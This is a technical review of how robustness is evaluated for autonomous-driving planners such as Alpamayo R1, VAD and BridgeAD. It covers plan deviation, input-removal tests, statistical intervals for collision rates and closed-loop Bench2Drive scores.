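If fog barely changes a planner's average error, the plans themselves may have barely changed, or many may have moved a long way, some towards the human driver's path and some away from it. Researchers can tell these cases apart by comparing the clean and perturbed plans in each scene. If the plans barely changed, the planner may be making little use of its cameras, which is not a desirable form of robustness. Researchers can check for this by removing or falsifying one input at a time.

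### Comparing plans scene by scene

Priyadershi and Frtunikj compared plans in this way for Alpamayo R1, using 1,996 recorded drives and eight perturbations of the camera images. Each plan covers 6.4 seconds, so errors are larger than for the three-second plans on nuScenes. The clean ADE is 2.00 m, compared with 6.32 m for a rule that continues straight ahead at the current speed. The last column shows the share of scenes where the written explanation changed by at least one word.

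| Perturbation | ADE increase | Plan deviation above 5 m | Explanation changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, σ = 10 | 0.01 m | 18.8% | 18.1% |
| Darkness (brightness × 0.4) | 0.05 m | 51.7% | 39.0% |
| Light fog (visibility about 500 m) | 0.06 m | 18.1% | 16.9% |
| Overexposure (brightness × 1.6) | 0.06 m | 34.7% | 31.9% |
| Noise, σ = 30 | 0.07 m | 48.5% | 35.0% |
| Heavy fog (visibility about 100 m) | 0.09 m | 47.3% | 33.8% |
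| Noise, σ = 50 | 0.15 m | 61.0% | 45.4% |
| Noise, σ = 70 | 0.30 m | 70.6% | 52.7% |

Darkness moves the plan past the 5 m threshold in 51.7% of scenes, compared with 18.1% for light fog, even though both have similarly small effects on ADE. The ADE increase in darkness is not statistically significant (p = 0.058).

These results don't contradict each other. Let $h_t$ be the human driver's position at step $t$, $a_t$ the clean plan's and $b_t$ the perturbed plan's. By the triangle inequality,

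$$\lVert b_t - h_t \rVert \;\le\; \lVert b_t - a_t \rVert + \lVert a_t - h_t \rVert$$

Averaging over all $T$ steps turns the left side into the perturbed ADE and the last term into the clean ADE, so

$$\mathrm{ADE}_{\text{perturbed}} - \mathrm{ADE}_{\text{clean}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert b_t - a_t \rVert = D$$

The same holds for averages over many scenes. The growth in error therefore can't exceed the mean plan deviation $D$, and it equals $D$ only if every shift points directly away from the human's position. If a waypoint is 2 m off and moves 1 m at a right angle to that error, it ends up 2.24 m off, so the error grows by 0.24 m.

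An average over all scenes can also suggest a weakness that may not exist. Alpamayo R1 has its lowest clean ADE (1.75 m) when following another vehicle, but perturbation raises the error in these scenes by up to 0.34 m, more than in most others. Priyadershi and Frtunikj conclude that the model is most brittle where it performs best. However, the root-mean-square formula from the section on robustness formulas predicts a larger increase where the clean error is lower, even if the model is no more fragile there. A shift that raises an error of 2.00 m to 2.30 m would raise one of 1.75 m to 2.09 m, also an increase of 0.34 m.

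### How far is a deviation of 5 m?

The paper's results confirm that its plan deviation is not divided by the number of waypoints. The mean deviation is 4.13 m over the 10,525 comparisons with unchanged explanations and 21.82 m over the 5,443 with changed ones, or 10.2 m overall. By the triangle inequality, the mean distance per waypoint between two plans can't exceed the sum of their ADEs from the human's path, which is only about 4.1 m.

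The total shift in the plans makes sense as a single norm over all 64 waypoints. Dividing it by $\sqrt{64} = 8$ gives a typical shift of about 1.3 m per waypoint. That is roughly ten times the rise in ADE, which averaged only 0.10 m over the eight perturbations.

The 5 m threshold, however, is much less dramatic than it sounds. The paper calls such a deviation "sufficient for multi-lane departure at highway speeds", but it corresponds to about 0.6 m per waypoint. Suppose that two plans follow the same lane and differ only by a constant speed. The shift then grows evenly along the path, and the deviation reaches 5 m when

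$$\Delta v \cdot 0.1\,\text{s} \cdot \sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{64} t^2} = 5\ \text{m}, \qquad \text{so } \Delta v \approx 0.17\ \text{m/s}$$

Driving 0.6 km/h slower is therefore enough to cross the threshold, with the two plans ending 1.1 m apart. A steady sideways drift that reached 3.5 m, roughly the width of a lane, would have a deviation of about 16 m. Darkness changed 51.7% of the plans, but many of these were probably harmless changes in speed. Reporting forward and sideways deviation separately would show how many of the plans left their lane.

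### The missing comparison between clean runs

Some of the deviation may come from how Alpamayo R1 produces its plans. It writes the explanation one word at a time, choosing each word partly at random. A second network then starts from random noise and refines it into a path, guided by the images and the explanation (*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*, 2026). This refinement takes five steps, according to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the paper that introduced the model.

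Priyadershi and Frtunikj reset the random seed before every run and argue that chance therefore doesn't contribute to the changes. But a fixed seed guarantees the same output only for the same input. If two words are almost equally likely, slight image noise can change which one the model chooses, and everything generated after it may differ. A new seed on the clean images could have had the same effect. The study doesn't compare clean runs with different seeds, which would show how often the plan moves by 5 m on unperturbed images. The 18.8% at the weakest noise level could be mostly this background variation.

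When the researchers ran the same perturbations again in a later experiment, the ADE differed from the first run by up to 0.10 m. That is more than the increase measured in the first run for six of the eight perturbations. With noise at σ = 30, the ADE in the second run was 1.97 m, slightly better than the clean 2.01 m.

In the first run, a straight line fit the results at the four noise levels better than logarithmic, power-law and saturating curves did. The linear fit is also weaker with this second run. The slope falls from 0.0048 to 0.0039 m per unit of σ, and the share of variation that the line explains ($R^2$) drops from 0.96 to about 0.75. Both runs still show clearly higher error under the strongest noise.

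The other sign comes from a test of six image filters meant to remove the noise. On average they reduced plan deviation by 0.3 to 0.7 m, which was not significant. They seemed to help in scenes where the deviation was above 30 m, reducing it by 9.8 m, and to do harm in scenes where it was below 10 m, adding 7.9 m. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest applying filters only when degradation is severe. But this pattern would also appear if the filters merely changed the plans at random, because scenes picked for an extreme deviation in one run tend to have a less extreme one in the next.

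### Do changed explanations predict changed plans?

The paper's main finding is that plans deviate by a mean of 21.8 m when the explanation changes and 4.1 m when it doesn't, or about 2.7 and 0.5 m per waypoint. In 98.9% of the changed explanations, the action or object was different, not just the wording. In one case, the explanation changed from keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead to nothing nearby needing attention.

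Across the eight perturbations, the share of changed explanations correlates at 0.99 with plan deviation. The paper describes this as a link to "trajectory errors", but deviation is not the same as error. The share's correlation with the increase in ADE, calculated from the table above, is about 0.80. Darkness, for example, changes more explanations than heavy fog but adds less error.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj propose using a changed explanation as an alarm. Under the weakest noise, it catches 78.7% of the plans that deviate by more than 5 m and goes off falsely for 4.1% of the rest. It is least reliable under the strongest noise, where it catches 63.3% and goes off falsely for 27.1%. It treats any deviation above 5 m as unsafe. It also needs a clean image of the same moment for comparison, which a car in fog doesn't have. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest comparing explanations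 from consecutive frames instead.

It is also unclear whether the explanation influences the plan or corrupted images change both. Preventing the model from writing an explanation raised its ADE on clean images from 2.01 to 2.31 m, as large an increase as the strongest noise caused, so the text seems to have some effect. But *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak effect in Alpamayo-1.5, a later version. Replacing its explanations with others changed the planned forward motion less than any other input change tested. According to *VLADriveBench* (2026), the two versions share an architecture, and the later one had extra training to align its explanations with its actions. If anything, its explanations should have more influence. It therefore seems more likely that corrupted images change both the explanation and the plan, and Priyadershi and Frtunikj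 themselves call the link correlational.

### VAD with blank images and false speeds

An input-removal test shows which inputs a plan depends on. In the best-known example, from December 2023, Li and colleagues altered the inputs of a VAD model whose planning module receives the ego status. The detection score in the table, out of 100, measures how well the model finds surrounding objects.

| Input | L2 | Collisions | Road boundary crossed | Detection score |
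|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% | 45.5 |
| Snow | 0.45 m | 0.32% | 2.82% | 36.1 |
| Fog | 0.45 m | 0.30% | 2.78% | 34.3 |
| Glare | 0.44 m | 0.26% | 2.63% | 41.7 |
| Rain | 0.45 m | 0.29% | 2.89% | 29.1 |
| Blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% | 0.0 |
| Speed reading halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% | 45.5 |
| Speed reading × 1.5 | 3.20 m | 3.08% | 7.01% | 45.5 |
| Speed reading set to zero | 6.16 m | 7.98% | 1.23% | 45.5 |

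With blank images, VAD detects nothing, yet its L2 error rises by only 9 cm. Snow adds 8 cm. The camera images reduce the L2 error by only 9 cm, so losing some of their information to bad weather has little effect on it. On RoboDriveBench's ratio scale, VAD without any images would have an MCL2 of 124%, which is better than UniAD's average of 142% with corrupted images.

Li and colleagues also tested a VAD model whose planning module does not receive the ego status. On clear images, it has an L2 error of 0.72 m and a collision rate of 0.54%. The model given the ego status and blank images has a lower L2 error and the same collision rate, but it crosses road boundaries more often (3.71% against 2.72%).

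The average collision rate also hides part of the harm from blank images. One second ahead, plans made from blank images had a recorded collision rate of 0%, compared with 0.04% for normal images. Three seconds ahead, the rate rose from 0.67% with normal images to 1.21% with blank ones. The car's current motion largely determines its position one second ahead but has much less influence on its position after three seconds.

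The speed reading has a far larger effect. Setting it to zero makes the planned path almost stationary, so the resulting error of 6.16 m is roughly the distance the car should have covered, averaged over the plan. Halving the reading or raising it by 50% gives about half that error. The length of the plan therefore seems to be nearly proportional to the speed reading, although the image sequence still shows the car's real speed. At a reading of 100 m/s, the average error is 208 m.

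These rows show which input controls the plan, but they don't estimate risk in ordinary driving, where a speed reading is rarely wrong by half. They also expose a flaw in the boundary measure, which gives its best result when the speed is set to zero, because a car that hardly moves can't leave the road.

### How a planner without cameras earns a perfect robustness score

Li and colleagues also trained Ego-MLP, a small network that receives only the ego status and the driving instruction. It is a version of AD-MLP without the car's past path, which they considered too much of a hint.

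| Planner, unaltered input | L2 | Collisions | Road boundary crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego-MLP (no cameras) | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD with ego status in its planning module | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD with ego status in its planning module | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |

Ego-MLP can match the others because the car drives straight in 73.9% of the nuScenes data, and keeping the same speed and direction is usually close to what the human driver did. Like AD-MLP, it plans exactly the same path in fog as in clear weather, so its MCL2 and MCC would be 100%. It even has the better perturbed score on L2, although that score is the hardest robustness measure to game. Its error is 0.35 m in any weather, while VAD's rises to 0.45 m in snow. Only its boundary crossings suggest that it plans without information about where the road is.

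A camera-based planner can learn the same behaviour. When Li and colleagues gave their BEV-Planner the ego status, it learned much faster, but its image features were most active around and behind the car instead of ahead of it. They infer that the network had learned almost nothing useful from the images. If speed alone predicts most of the recorded path, learning to use the images can reduce the training error only slightly.

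The cameras matter more in turns, which are rare in the test frames. Training BEV-Planner to also recognise the map lowered its collision rate in turns from 2.25% to 0.78%. Its overall rate still rose from 0.59% to 0.89%, because the extra task increased collisions on straight roads, which make up most of the test frames.

Later papers sometimes overstate this result. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) says Li and colleagues showed that removing the perception input leaves nuScenes scores almost unchanged, but they showed this only for one VAD model with the ego status in its planning module. The finding doesn't hold for every planner, but it is a good reason to run a blank-image test before treating a flat L2 error, such as CoIRL-AD's in noise and snow, as evidence of robustness.

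### Is a large drop a fault?

BridgeAD, the planner introduced in *Bridging Past and Future*, receives no ego status. Its scores react very differently when images disappear:

| Images | L2 | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| All six cameras | 0.59 m | 0.09% |
| Front camera only | 0.68 m | 0.22% |
| Blank | 2.76 m | 1.83% |

BridgeAD clearly depends on its cameras. Judged by L2 error, the front camera provides nearly all of the useful information. But the collision rate more than doubles without the other five cameras, so they seem to matter mainly in the few scenes where another road user is close.

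Still, the increase to 2.76 m does not cleanly measure how well BridgeAD perceives the road. Without the ego status, BridgeAD estimates its own speed largely from the images, so blanking them also removes that information. A network that has not encountered blank frames before may also respond to them erratically. Without images, BridgeAD even does worse on both metrics than a rule that continues straight at the current speed and uses no vision.

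This is itself a weakness, because real cameras fail. A good planner would rely heavily on clear images but also have a fallback for when they disappear, such as using the speed reading and slowing down.

A blank-image score is most useful next to the scores for milder disturbances. If $c$ is the clean error, the share of the cameras' contribution that fog removes is

$$\frac{p_{\text{fog}} - c}{p_{\text{blank}} - c}$$

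VAD's L2 error hardly grows in fog, but the cameras had reduced that error only slightly, and fog removes most of the reduction. The ratio is 0.08/0.09, or roughly nine tenths, although rounding makes a ratio of such small numbers imprecise. The BridgeAD paper has no fog test, so the same comparison can't be made for BridgeAD.

Some designers now try to limit the influence of the ego status. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) presents AdaptiveAD, which makes one planning decision from the surroundings alone and keeps the ego status out of the network that processes the images. The paper reports that this reduces the planner's reliance on the ego status.

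### Replacing the cameras with memories

A planner can depend on its cameras and still not react to traffic, because images show both the road layout and the traffic on it. To separate the two, *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) replaces the current camera view of DrivoR, a recent camera-based planner, with stored image features from up to ten earlier drives within 20 m of the same spot. These features can show a junction or a crossing, but not the vehicles currently there.

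Their main test was NAVSIM, which briefly simulates a four-second plan based on real recordings. Its scores, PDMS in the first version and EPDMS in the second, combine measures of collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Test | With cameras | Without cameras | With memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM v1 (PDMS) | 93.7 | 72.9 | 91.1 |
| NAVSIM v2 (EPDMS) | 46.7 | 28.3 | 45.0 |
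| Bench2Drive (Driving Score) | 61.0 | 11.6 | 34.7 |
| RealEngine, added road users (PDMS) | 53.8 | 39.2 | 28.1 |

Removing the cameras lowers DrivoR's score on NAVSIM v1 by 20.8 points, which shows that it depends on its images. But memories restore 18.2 of those points, so most of the drop evidently came from not knowing the road layout rather than from not seeing other vehicles. A disturbance that hid every road user but left the road visible might lower a planner's score on this benchmark by only two or three points.

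Löwens and colleagues give two reasons why the version with memories seldom collides. It drives more cautiously where traffic is usually dense, and the ego status at the start often shows that the human driver has already begun to brake. Over four seconds, continuing to brake is usually enough to avoid a collision. On Bench2Drive, memories restore less than half of the loss. Every scenario there begins with the car standing still, so the ego status gives no such clue, and the routes are much longer. In RealEngine, a simulator that can insert extra road users into recorded scenes, the version with memories does even worse than the one without cameras.

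### Adding a hazard instead of removing an input

Removing an input produces a situation that was not in the planner's training data, so the response may partly reflect how unusual the input is. Cercola and colleagues ran removal tests on Alpamayo-1.5 and also compared pairs of simulated scenes, which they built to be identical except that one contained a stationary obstacle in the car's lane.

On 120 real recordings, removing the car's past motion changed the planned forward movement about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. In a second set of 120 recordings, with roadworks, crowds and unusual traffic, the factor was about 12. Most of this difference disappeared for sideways movement. VAD shows a similar pattern: past speed largely determines how far the plan goes, while the cameras have more influence on where it steers.

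In the simulated pairs, 58.1% of the sampled plans hit the obstacle. The network's internal image features encoded the obstacle, because a simple classifier could tell from them almost without error whether one was present. At a distance of 8 m, most plans braked nearly to a stop, but too late. Alpamayo-1.5 also hit stationary vehicles in a closed-loop simulator, although it could still have stopped in time.

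The explanations were also a poor guide to the plan. When the researchers took a vehicle stopped 8 m ahead and turned it sideways across the lane, the share of explanations that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 m. Senna, another planner built on a language model, planned to slow down or stop in 12% of cases with or without a stopped vehicle ahead, even though its text often mentioned the vehicle.

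One of the paper's arguments is weaker. In 273 real scenes with a stationary object ahead, the plan's length was related to the car's speed but not clearly to the object's distance. Cercola and colleagues take this as further evidence that the plan doesn't respond to hazards. But most of these objects were vehicles parked at the kerb, and none required the car to brake, so a careful human driver would also have paid little attention to their distance.

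The measure can also mislead. When the researchers repeatedly fed the same frame to a different planner, VaVAM, its plans no longer hit any obstacles, but only because they had become too short to reach them. Short plans also explain VAD's excellent boundary score at zero speed.

In the 273 real scenes, 2.5% of Alpamayo-1.5's plans overlapped an object, compared with 58.1% in the simulated scenes. Human drivers seldom approach a stationary obstacle in their own lane at speed, so recordings contain few chances to observe this failure. Cercola and colleagues found only a handful of such frames in nuScenes. If a planner failed in all of them, its average L2 error would hardly change, and its collision rate would include only a few more overlaps.

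## Statistical uncertainty in collision-rate growth

Clean collision rates on nuScenes are so low that percentage growth under perturbation can depend on fewer than 20 frames. A reported growth of 150% may then be compatible with true growth anywhere from 10% to 470%. Standard methods can estimate this uncertainty, and several driving benchmarks from 2026 use them.

### How many collisions make 0.14%?

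RoboDriveVLM has a clean collision rate of 0.14% in RoboDriveBench, or about eight of 5,869 frames. One more collision would raise the rate by an eighth.

But eight is the right count only if the rate describes a single horizon. Most published rates are means over 1, 2 and 3 seconds, so multiplying them by the number of frames doesn't give the number of overlaps. For MOVER, 0.117% of 5,119 frames is six, but its plans had 18 overlaps, 14 of them at 3 seconds. Those overlaps lie in 14 to 18 different frames, because a plan that overlaps something at both 2 and 3 seconds counts twice.

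The standard error (the typical size of chance variation) depends on this distinction. It is 41% for six independent events, 24% for 18 overlaps in 18 separate frames, and 29% if every plan that overlaps something early also does so at 3 seconds. MOVER's rate is therefore less uncertain than a rate based on six independent events, but readers can work this out only because the paper gives the raw counts.

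Under the averaged convention, a collision rate has no simple conversion to a count, because an overlap at 0.5 seconds is weighted 5.5 times as heavily as one at 3 seconds.

### An interval for the growth

Suppose that, at a single horizon, a planner's plans overlap something in 8 frames on clean images and in 20 frames in fog. With $x_c$ and $x_p$ for these two counts, the ratio is $R = x_p/x_c = 2.5$, a relative growth of 150%. The usual approximate 95% interval works with the logarithm of the ratio:

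$$\mathrm{SE}(\ln R) \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{x_c} + \frac{1}{x_p}} \qquad\qquad R \cdot e^{\pm 1.96\,\mathrm{SE}}$$

Assuming all 28 events are independent, the standard error is $\sqrt{1/8 + 1/20} = 0.42$, and the interval runs from 1.1 to 5.7. Most of the uncertainty comes from the clean count, which is only eight events. Even if the collision rate in fog were known exactly, the ratio would still be uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

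The absolute increase of 12 frames is also uncertain. Its standard error is $\sqrt{8 + 20} = 5.3$ frames, so its interval runs from about 2 to 22 frames, or 0.03 to 0.38 percentage points. Medical researchers call these two measures the risk ratio and the risk difference, and often report both.

An advantage of the difference over the ratio is that it doesn't change when the collision check adds the same number of false collisions to both counts. Zhai and colleagues found that about 2% of recorded human paths overlap an obstacle on a coarse grid, although the drivers hit nothing. That is 14 times RoboDriveVLM's clean collision rate. If eight such false collisions were added to each count in the example, the counts would rise from 8 and 20 to 16 and 28. The ratio would fall from 2.5 to 1.75, but the difference would still be 12.

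A test can also be too small to detect an effect that matters. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled collision rate, a test needs about 25 independent collisions under clean conditions and 50 under perturbation. At a clean collision rate of 0.14%, this requires nearly 18,000 frames, three times the size of the nuScenes validation set. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for updates to driving planners, reports a similar calculation for its closed-loop score. With eight scenarios per task group, the smallest change it could reliably detect was 0.08 for one update method and 0.10 for another. Detecting a change of 0.05 would have required 21 scenarios per group for the first method and 32 for the second.

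### Why neighbouring frames are not independent

The labelled frames in nuScenes are half a second apart and each plan covers three seconds, so six successive plans cover the moment when the car passes a parked lorry. If the planner steers too close to the lorry, that one mistake can appear in up to six frames. The validation set has thousands of frames but only 150 scenes.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to statistics for language-model tests, gives a correction for questions that come in related groups. It works equally well for frames that come in scenes:

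$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{scenes}}^2 = \mathrm{SE}^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{\text{pairs}} u_a\,u_b$$

Here $\mathrm{SE}$ is the ordinary standard error, $n$ is the number of frames, and the sum runs over every pair of frames $a$ and $b$ from the same scene. Each frame's $u$ is its collision indicator (1 if the plan collides, 0 otherwise) minus the overall collision rate. The added term is large when several collisions occur in the same scene. If the eight clean collisions come from four scenes with two each, the added term is about equal to $\mathrm{SE}^2$, and the standard error grows by a factor of about 1.4.

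If the 20 collisions in fog also come in pairs, the interval for the ratio widens from 1.1–5.7 to 0.8–8.0, which is compatible with fog having no effect.

### Rounding

Papers usually report collision rates to two decimal places, which is coarse for rates this low. DistillDrive's rate rises from 0.07% to 0.31% under noise, but the unrounded values could be as close as 0.075% and 0.305% or as far apart as 0.065% and 0.315%, so the ratio lies between about 4.1 and 4.8. The absolute increase, 0.23 to 0.25 percentage points, is less sensitive to rounding.

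Rounding affects recovery rates even more, because they divide one small difference by another. The repair method of Fang and colleagues lowers DistillDrive's collision rate from 0.31% to 0.28%, a reported recovery of 12.5%. Given the rounding, the actual recovery could be anywhere from 8% to 17%.

In darkness, RoboDriveVLM's collision rate rises from 0.14% to 0.25%, a ratio of 179%. *RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports 172.09%, presumably calculated from less rounded rates. The data don't support reporting this ratio to two decimal places.

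### Comparing the same scenes

A better analysis starts by pairing the clean and perturbed runs. Suppose six of the eight clean collisions in the example also occur in fog. Then 14 frames have a collision only in fog, and two have a collision only on clean images. The increase is still 12, but only these 16 frames contribute to its uncertainty. The standard error falls from 5.3 to $\sqrt{16} = 4$, and the interval narrows from 2–22 frames to 4–20.

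*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the general formula for $n$ items with scores $s_A$ and $s_B$:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(s_A - s_B)/n}$$

This is smaller than the unpaired error whenever the same items tend to be hard in both runs.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj's results show how much pairing can help. At their second-strongest noise level, Alpamayo R1's ADE has a 95% interval of 2.07 to 2.24 m. This slightly overlaps the interval for clean images, which is about 1.92 to 2.08 m when calculated from the published spread. An unpaired test would give a p-value of about 0.01, but they report $4 \times 10^{-7}$, which must come from comparing each scene's error with and without noise.

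The bootstrap, a method based on repeated random resampling, can handle both pairing and related frames:

1. Run the planner on clean and perturbed versions of the same frames, and record for each frame and horizon whether the plan overlaps anything.
2. Draw 150 scenes at random from the 150 validation scenes, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Calculate the clean rate, the perturbed rate and the increase from all the frames in the drawn scenes.
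4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times. The middle 95% of the increases is the interval.

*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares two methods of predicting when a plan will collide. It resamples whole nuScenes scenes 2,000 times and evaluates both methods on the same draws. *Learning to Explain While Planning* (2026) also resamples whole scenarios.

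The unit of resampling still needs thought. *PlanContext* (2026) compares 23 driving models with 10,000 resamples of 5,911 short scenes. Any scenes from the same drive may share a road, weather and traffic. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) resamples driving logs as well as scenes, which helps account for this.

### Comparing two planners' increases

To claim that fog harms planner B more than planner A, a study has to test the difference between their increases:

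$$(p_B - c_B) - (p_A - c_A)$$

Showing that one planner is more robust than another requires testing the difference between their increases in collisions, even when only one increase is statistically significant. Suppose fog raises B's count from 8 to 20 and A's from 10 to 18. B's increase of 12 has an interval of 2 to 22, which excludes zero, while A's increase of 8 has an interval of −2 to 18, which includes it. But the difference between the increases is only 4, with an interval of about −11 to 19 if all the counts are independent, so the data don't show that either planner is more robust.

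Zhu and colleagues use the same kind of comparison to ask whether the benefit of optimising a planner depends on how a simulator carries out its plans. They mark every score change that fails their statistical checks. On NAVSIM, optimisation raised the EPDMS of two planners by 0.003, and neither change passed. A third planner's EPDMS fell by 0.003, and that change did pass. The reliability of a change therefore depends on the variation between scenes as well as on the size of the change.

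A non-significant increase in collisions is not evidence of robustness. If a planner's count of collision frames rises from 8 to 10, the interval for the increase runs from −6 to 10 frames, so its true collision rate may have more than doubled. To claim that fog does no harm, researchers must set the largest acceptable increase in advance and show that the interval stays below it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such limits for language models. It also compares two samples from the same unchanged model to measure how much the results vary by chance. The paper cites a finding that the standard errors reported in typical language-model tests are 40 to 60% too small.

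### Many corruptions, many chances of a false alarm

RoboDriveBench tests seven systems under six sensor corruptions, which gives 42 comparisons with collision rates on clean data. Even if no corruption had any effect, testing each comparison at the usual 5% level would flag about two as significant.

Holm's method corrects for multiple comparisons. It sorts the p-values of all $m$ tests from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies the correction to every comparison so that authors can't pick a favourable subset first.

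In the Alpamayo R1 study, six of the eight perturbations significantly increase ADE (p < 0.05). After Holm's correction for multiple comparisons, applied here to the published p-values, four increases remain significant: those for both fog levels and the two strongest noise levels. Overexposure (p = 0.025) and noise at σ = 30 (p = 0.020) are no longer significant. The corrected result for noise at σ = 30 seems right, since the error in the second run was slightly lower than the error on clean input.

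### When there are no clean collisions

At a one-second horizon, DistillDrive's collision rate is 0.00% on clean inputs and 0.06% under noise, or roughly three frames in 5,119. The ratio of the two rates is undefined because the clean rate is zero. A common workaround is to add half a collision to both counts, which gives a ratio of 7 with an interval from 0.4 to 136. Adding a whole collision gives a ratio of 4, so the estimate depends mostly on the arbitrary constant added.

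It is better to report the difference of 0.06 percentage points and an upper limit for the clean rate. If $n$ independent frames contain no collisions, the 95% upper limit is about $3/n$, which is also 0.06% here. The clean rate could therefore be as high as the one measured under noise.

The bootstrap has a related problem even when the clean count is above zero. If all the clean collisions come from four of the 150 scenes, about 1.7% of the resamples contain none of those scenes. The ratio is undefined in those resamples, though the increase can still be calculated.

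### How averages assign weights

An average over corruption types weights them equally by default. In tests by Fang and colleagues, the mean collision rate across noise, fog, snow and brightness changes is 0.25% for DistillDrive and 0.35% for CoIRL-AD. Adding a fifth type, which combines position error with motion blur, changes the means to 0.35% for DistillDrive and 0.32% for CoIRL-AD. CoIRL-AD has the lower mean whenever the fifth type has more than 15% of the weight. The result for this type is also the least certain of the five, because CoIRL-AD may never have received the false position.

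The average error also depends on how the severity levels are weighted. In darkness, RoboDriveVLM's L2 error is 0.39, 0.40 and 0.91 m at the three levels. The unweighted average is 0.57 m, with the darkest level counting for a third. If the levels made up 70%, 20% and 10% of dark driving, the weighted average would be 0.44 m and the MCL2 would fall from 144% to about 114%.

Ideally, the weights would reflect how often a car encounters each condition where it is meant to drive. Benchmark designers can't know these frequencies for every user, but they can publish the results for each condition so that readers can apply their own weights. *ContinualDrive* gives its task groups equal weight and resamples scenarios within each group, which keeps the weights fixed from one resample to the next.

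### What the robustness studies report

Of three recent robustness studies, Priyadershi and Frtunikj's has the most statistical detail. They give 95% bootstrap intervals for ADE at four noise levels and p-values for all eight perturbations, and they correct their tests of image filters for multiple comparisons. Their set-up doesn't measure collisions, so they have no such statistics for collision rates.

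Fang and colleagues average every result over three runs with different random seeds. Averaging reduces the effect of random seeds but not the uncertainty from having only 150 scenes. The paper gives a standard deviation for the repair method's running time but not for its L2 errors or collision rates.

*RoboDriveVLM* reports neither uncertainty intervals nor repeated runs in its main text. Repeating a run would probably change little for most of its language-model systems, because they always choose the most likely next word. But the version with test-time adaptation adapts to 32 randomly chosen samples before scoring, so another draw could give different collision rates. Its reported gains over the unadapted version are often only 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points, equivalent to one or two frames at a single horizon.

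## Closed-loop simulation under perturbation

Once a planner steers the car, each planning error changes what the car's sensors pick up next. A small error can build up until the car leaves its lane, or the planner can correct it within a few seconds. Open-loop tests don't show which will happen, because they put the car back on the human driver's path at every frame. Closed-loop simulators do, but some of their scores reward a car for standing still. On one popular set of routes, a driver that ignores every sensor scores higher than some planners do when noise is added.

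### How a small error grows

Suppose a planner makes a new plan every half second, and let $y_k$ be the car's sideways distance from the correct path at step $k$. At each step the disturbance pushes the car sideways by $b$, and the planner removes a share $g$ of the existing offset:

$$y_{k+1} = (1-g)\,y_k + b$$

If each step pushes the car $b = 0.1$ m off the correct path and the planner removes a fraction $g = 0.2$ of the offset, the car settles at $b/g = 0.5$ m from the path. If the planner corrects none of the offset, the car is 2 m off after ten seconds, far enough to be in the next lane.

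Open-loop evaluation measures the effect of $b$ but not $g$, because it resets the offset to zero before every plan. If fog leaves the push at 0.1 m but hides the lane markings, so that the planner removes only 5% of the offset per step, the limit rises from 0.5 to 2 m while the open-loop error stays the same.

The car's offset also depends on how the errors vary over time. If the 0.1 m push changes direction at random at each step, most of the pushes cancel out, and a planner that removes 20% of the offset per step has a typical offset of only 0.17 m. A constant push of the same size has a similar L2 error but takes the car three times as far from its path.

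### Driving Score and success rate

The Driving Score (DS) multiplies the share of a route that the car completes by a penalty for each infraction, then averages over the $n$ routes:

$$\mathrm{DS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{RC}_i \prod_j p_j^{\,m_{ij}}$$

Here $\mathrm{RC}_i$ is the percentage of route $i$ completed, $m_{ij}$ is the number of infractions of type $j$, and $p_j$ is the penalty factor for that type, which is below 1. If hitting a vehicle has a factor of 0.6, a car that finishes a route with one such collision scores 60, and with two it scores 36. The success rate is a stricter metric, the percentage of routes the car finishes in time and without an infraction.

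A planner's Driving Score in Bench2Drive may partly reflect the benchmark's controller rather than the planner. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer et al., 2026) found that the default controller sometimes ignores the planner's path and steers towards the next navigation point on the route. In some scenarios it does this in more than half of all frames. With this behaviour switched off on Dev10, a ten-route subset of the benchmark, UniAD's Driving Score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while VAD's stayed at about 52.

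Fog in the images can't move the navigation point, so a planner whose controller uses that point may look robust because the controller keeps the car on the road. Of the eight models that Aghajanzadeh and colleagues examined, only UniAD and VAD use the default controller, so the problem doesn't affect every score.

UniAD's unperturbed run also differs from the training data in how far the navigation point is ahead of the car. This distance is typically 5 m in the training data but 65 m for UniAD in the benchmark. Moving the point closer raised UniAD's score from 19.8 to 26.1 and VAD's from 52.5 to 59.3.

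Aghajanzadeh and colleagues also tested a driver that ignores its sensors, travels at a constant 5 m/s and steers towards the navigation point. It had a Driving Score of 48.6 and a success rate of 20% on the ten routes.

### Noise on ten Bench2Drive routes

Fang and colleagues ran five planners on the same ten routes with Gaussian noise at severity level 5. The last column compares each planner's score under noise with the blind driver's score, which noise can't change.

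| Planner | Driving Score, clean → noise | Drop | Success | Routes with a collision | Lead over blind driver in noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 89.0 → 68.6 | 20.4 (23%) | 70 → 40% | 20 → 40% | 20.1 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 82.6 → 40.6 | 42.0 (51%) | 60 → 10% | 20 → 80% | −8.0 |
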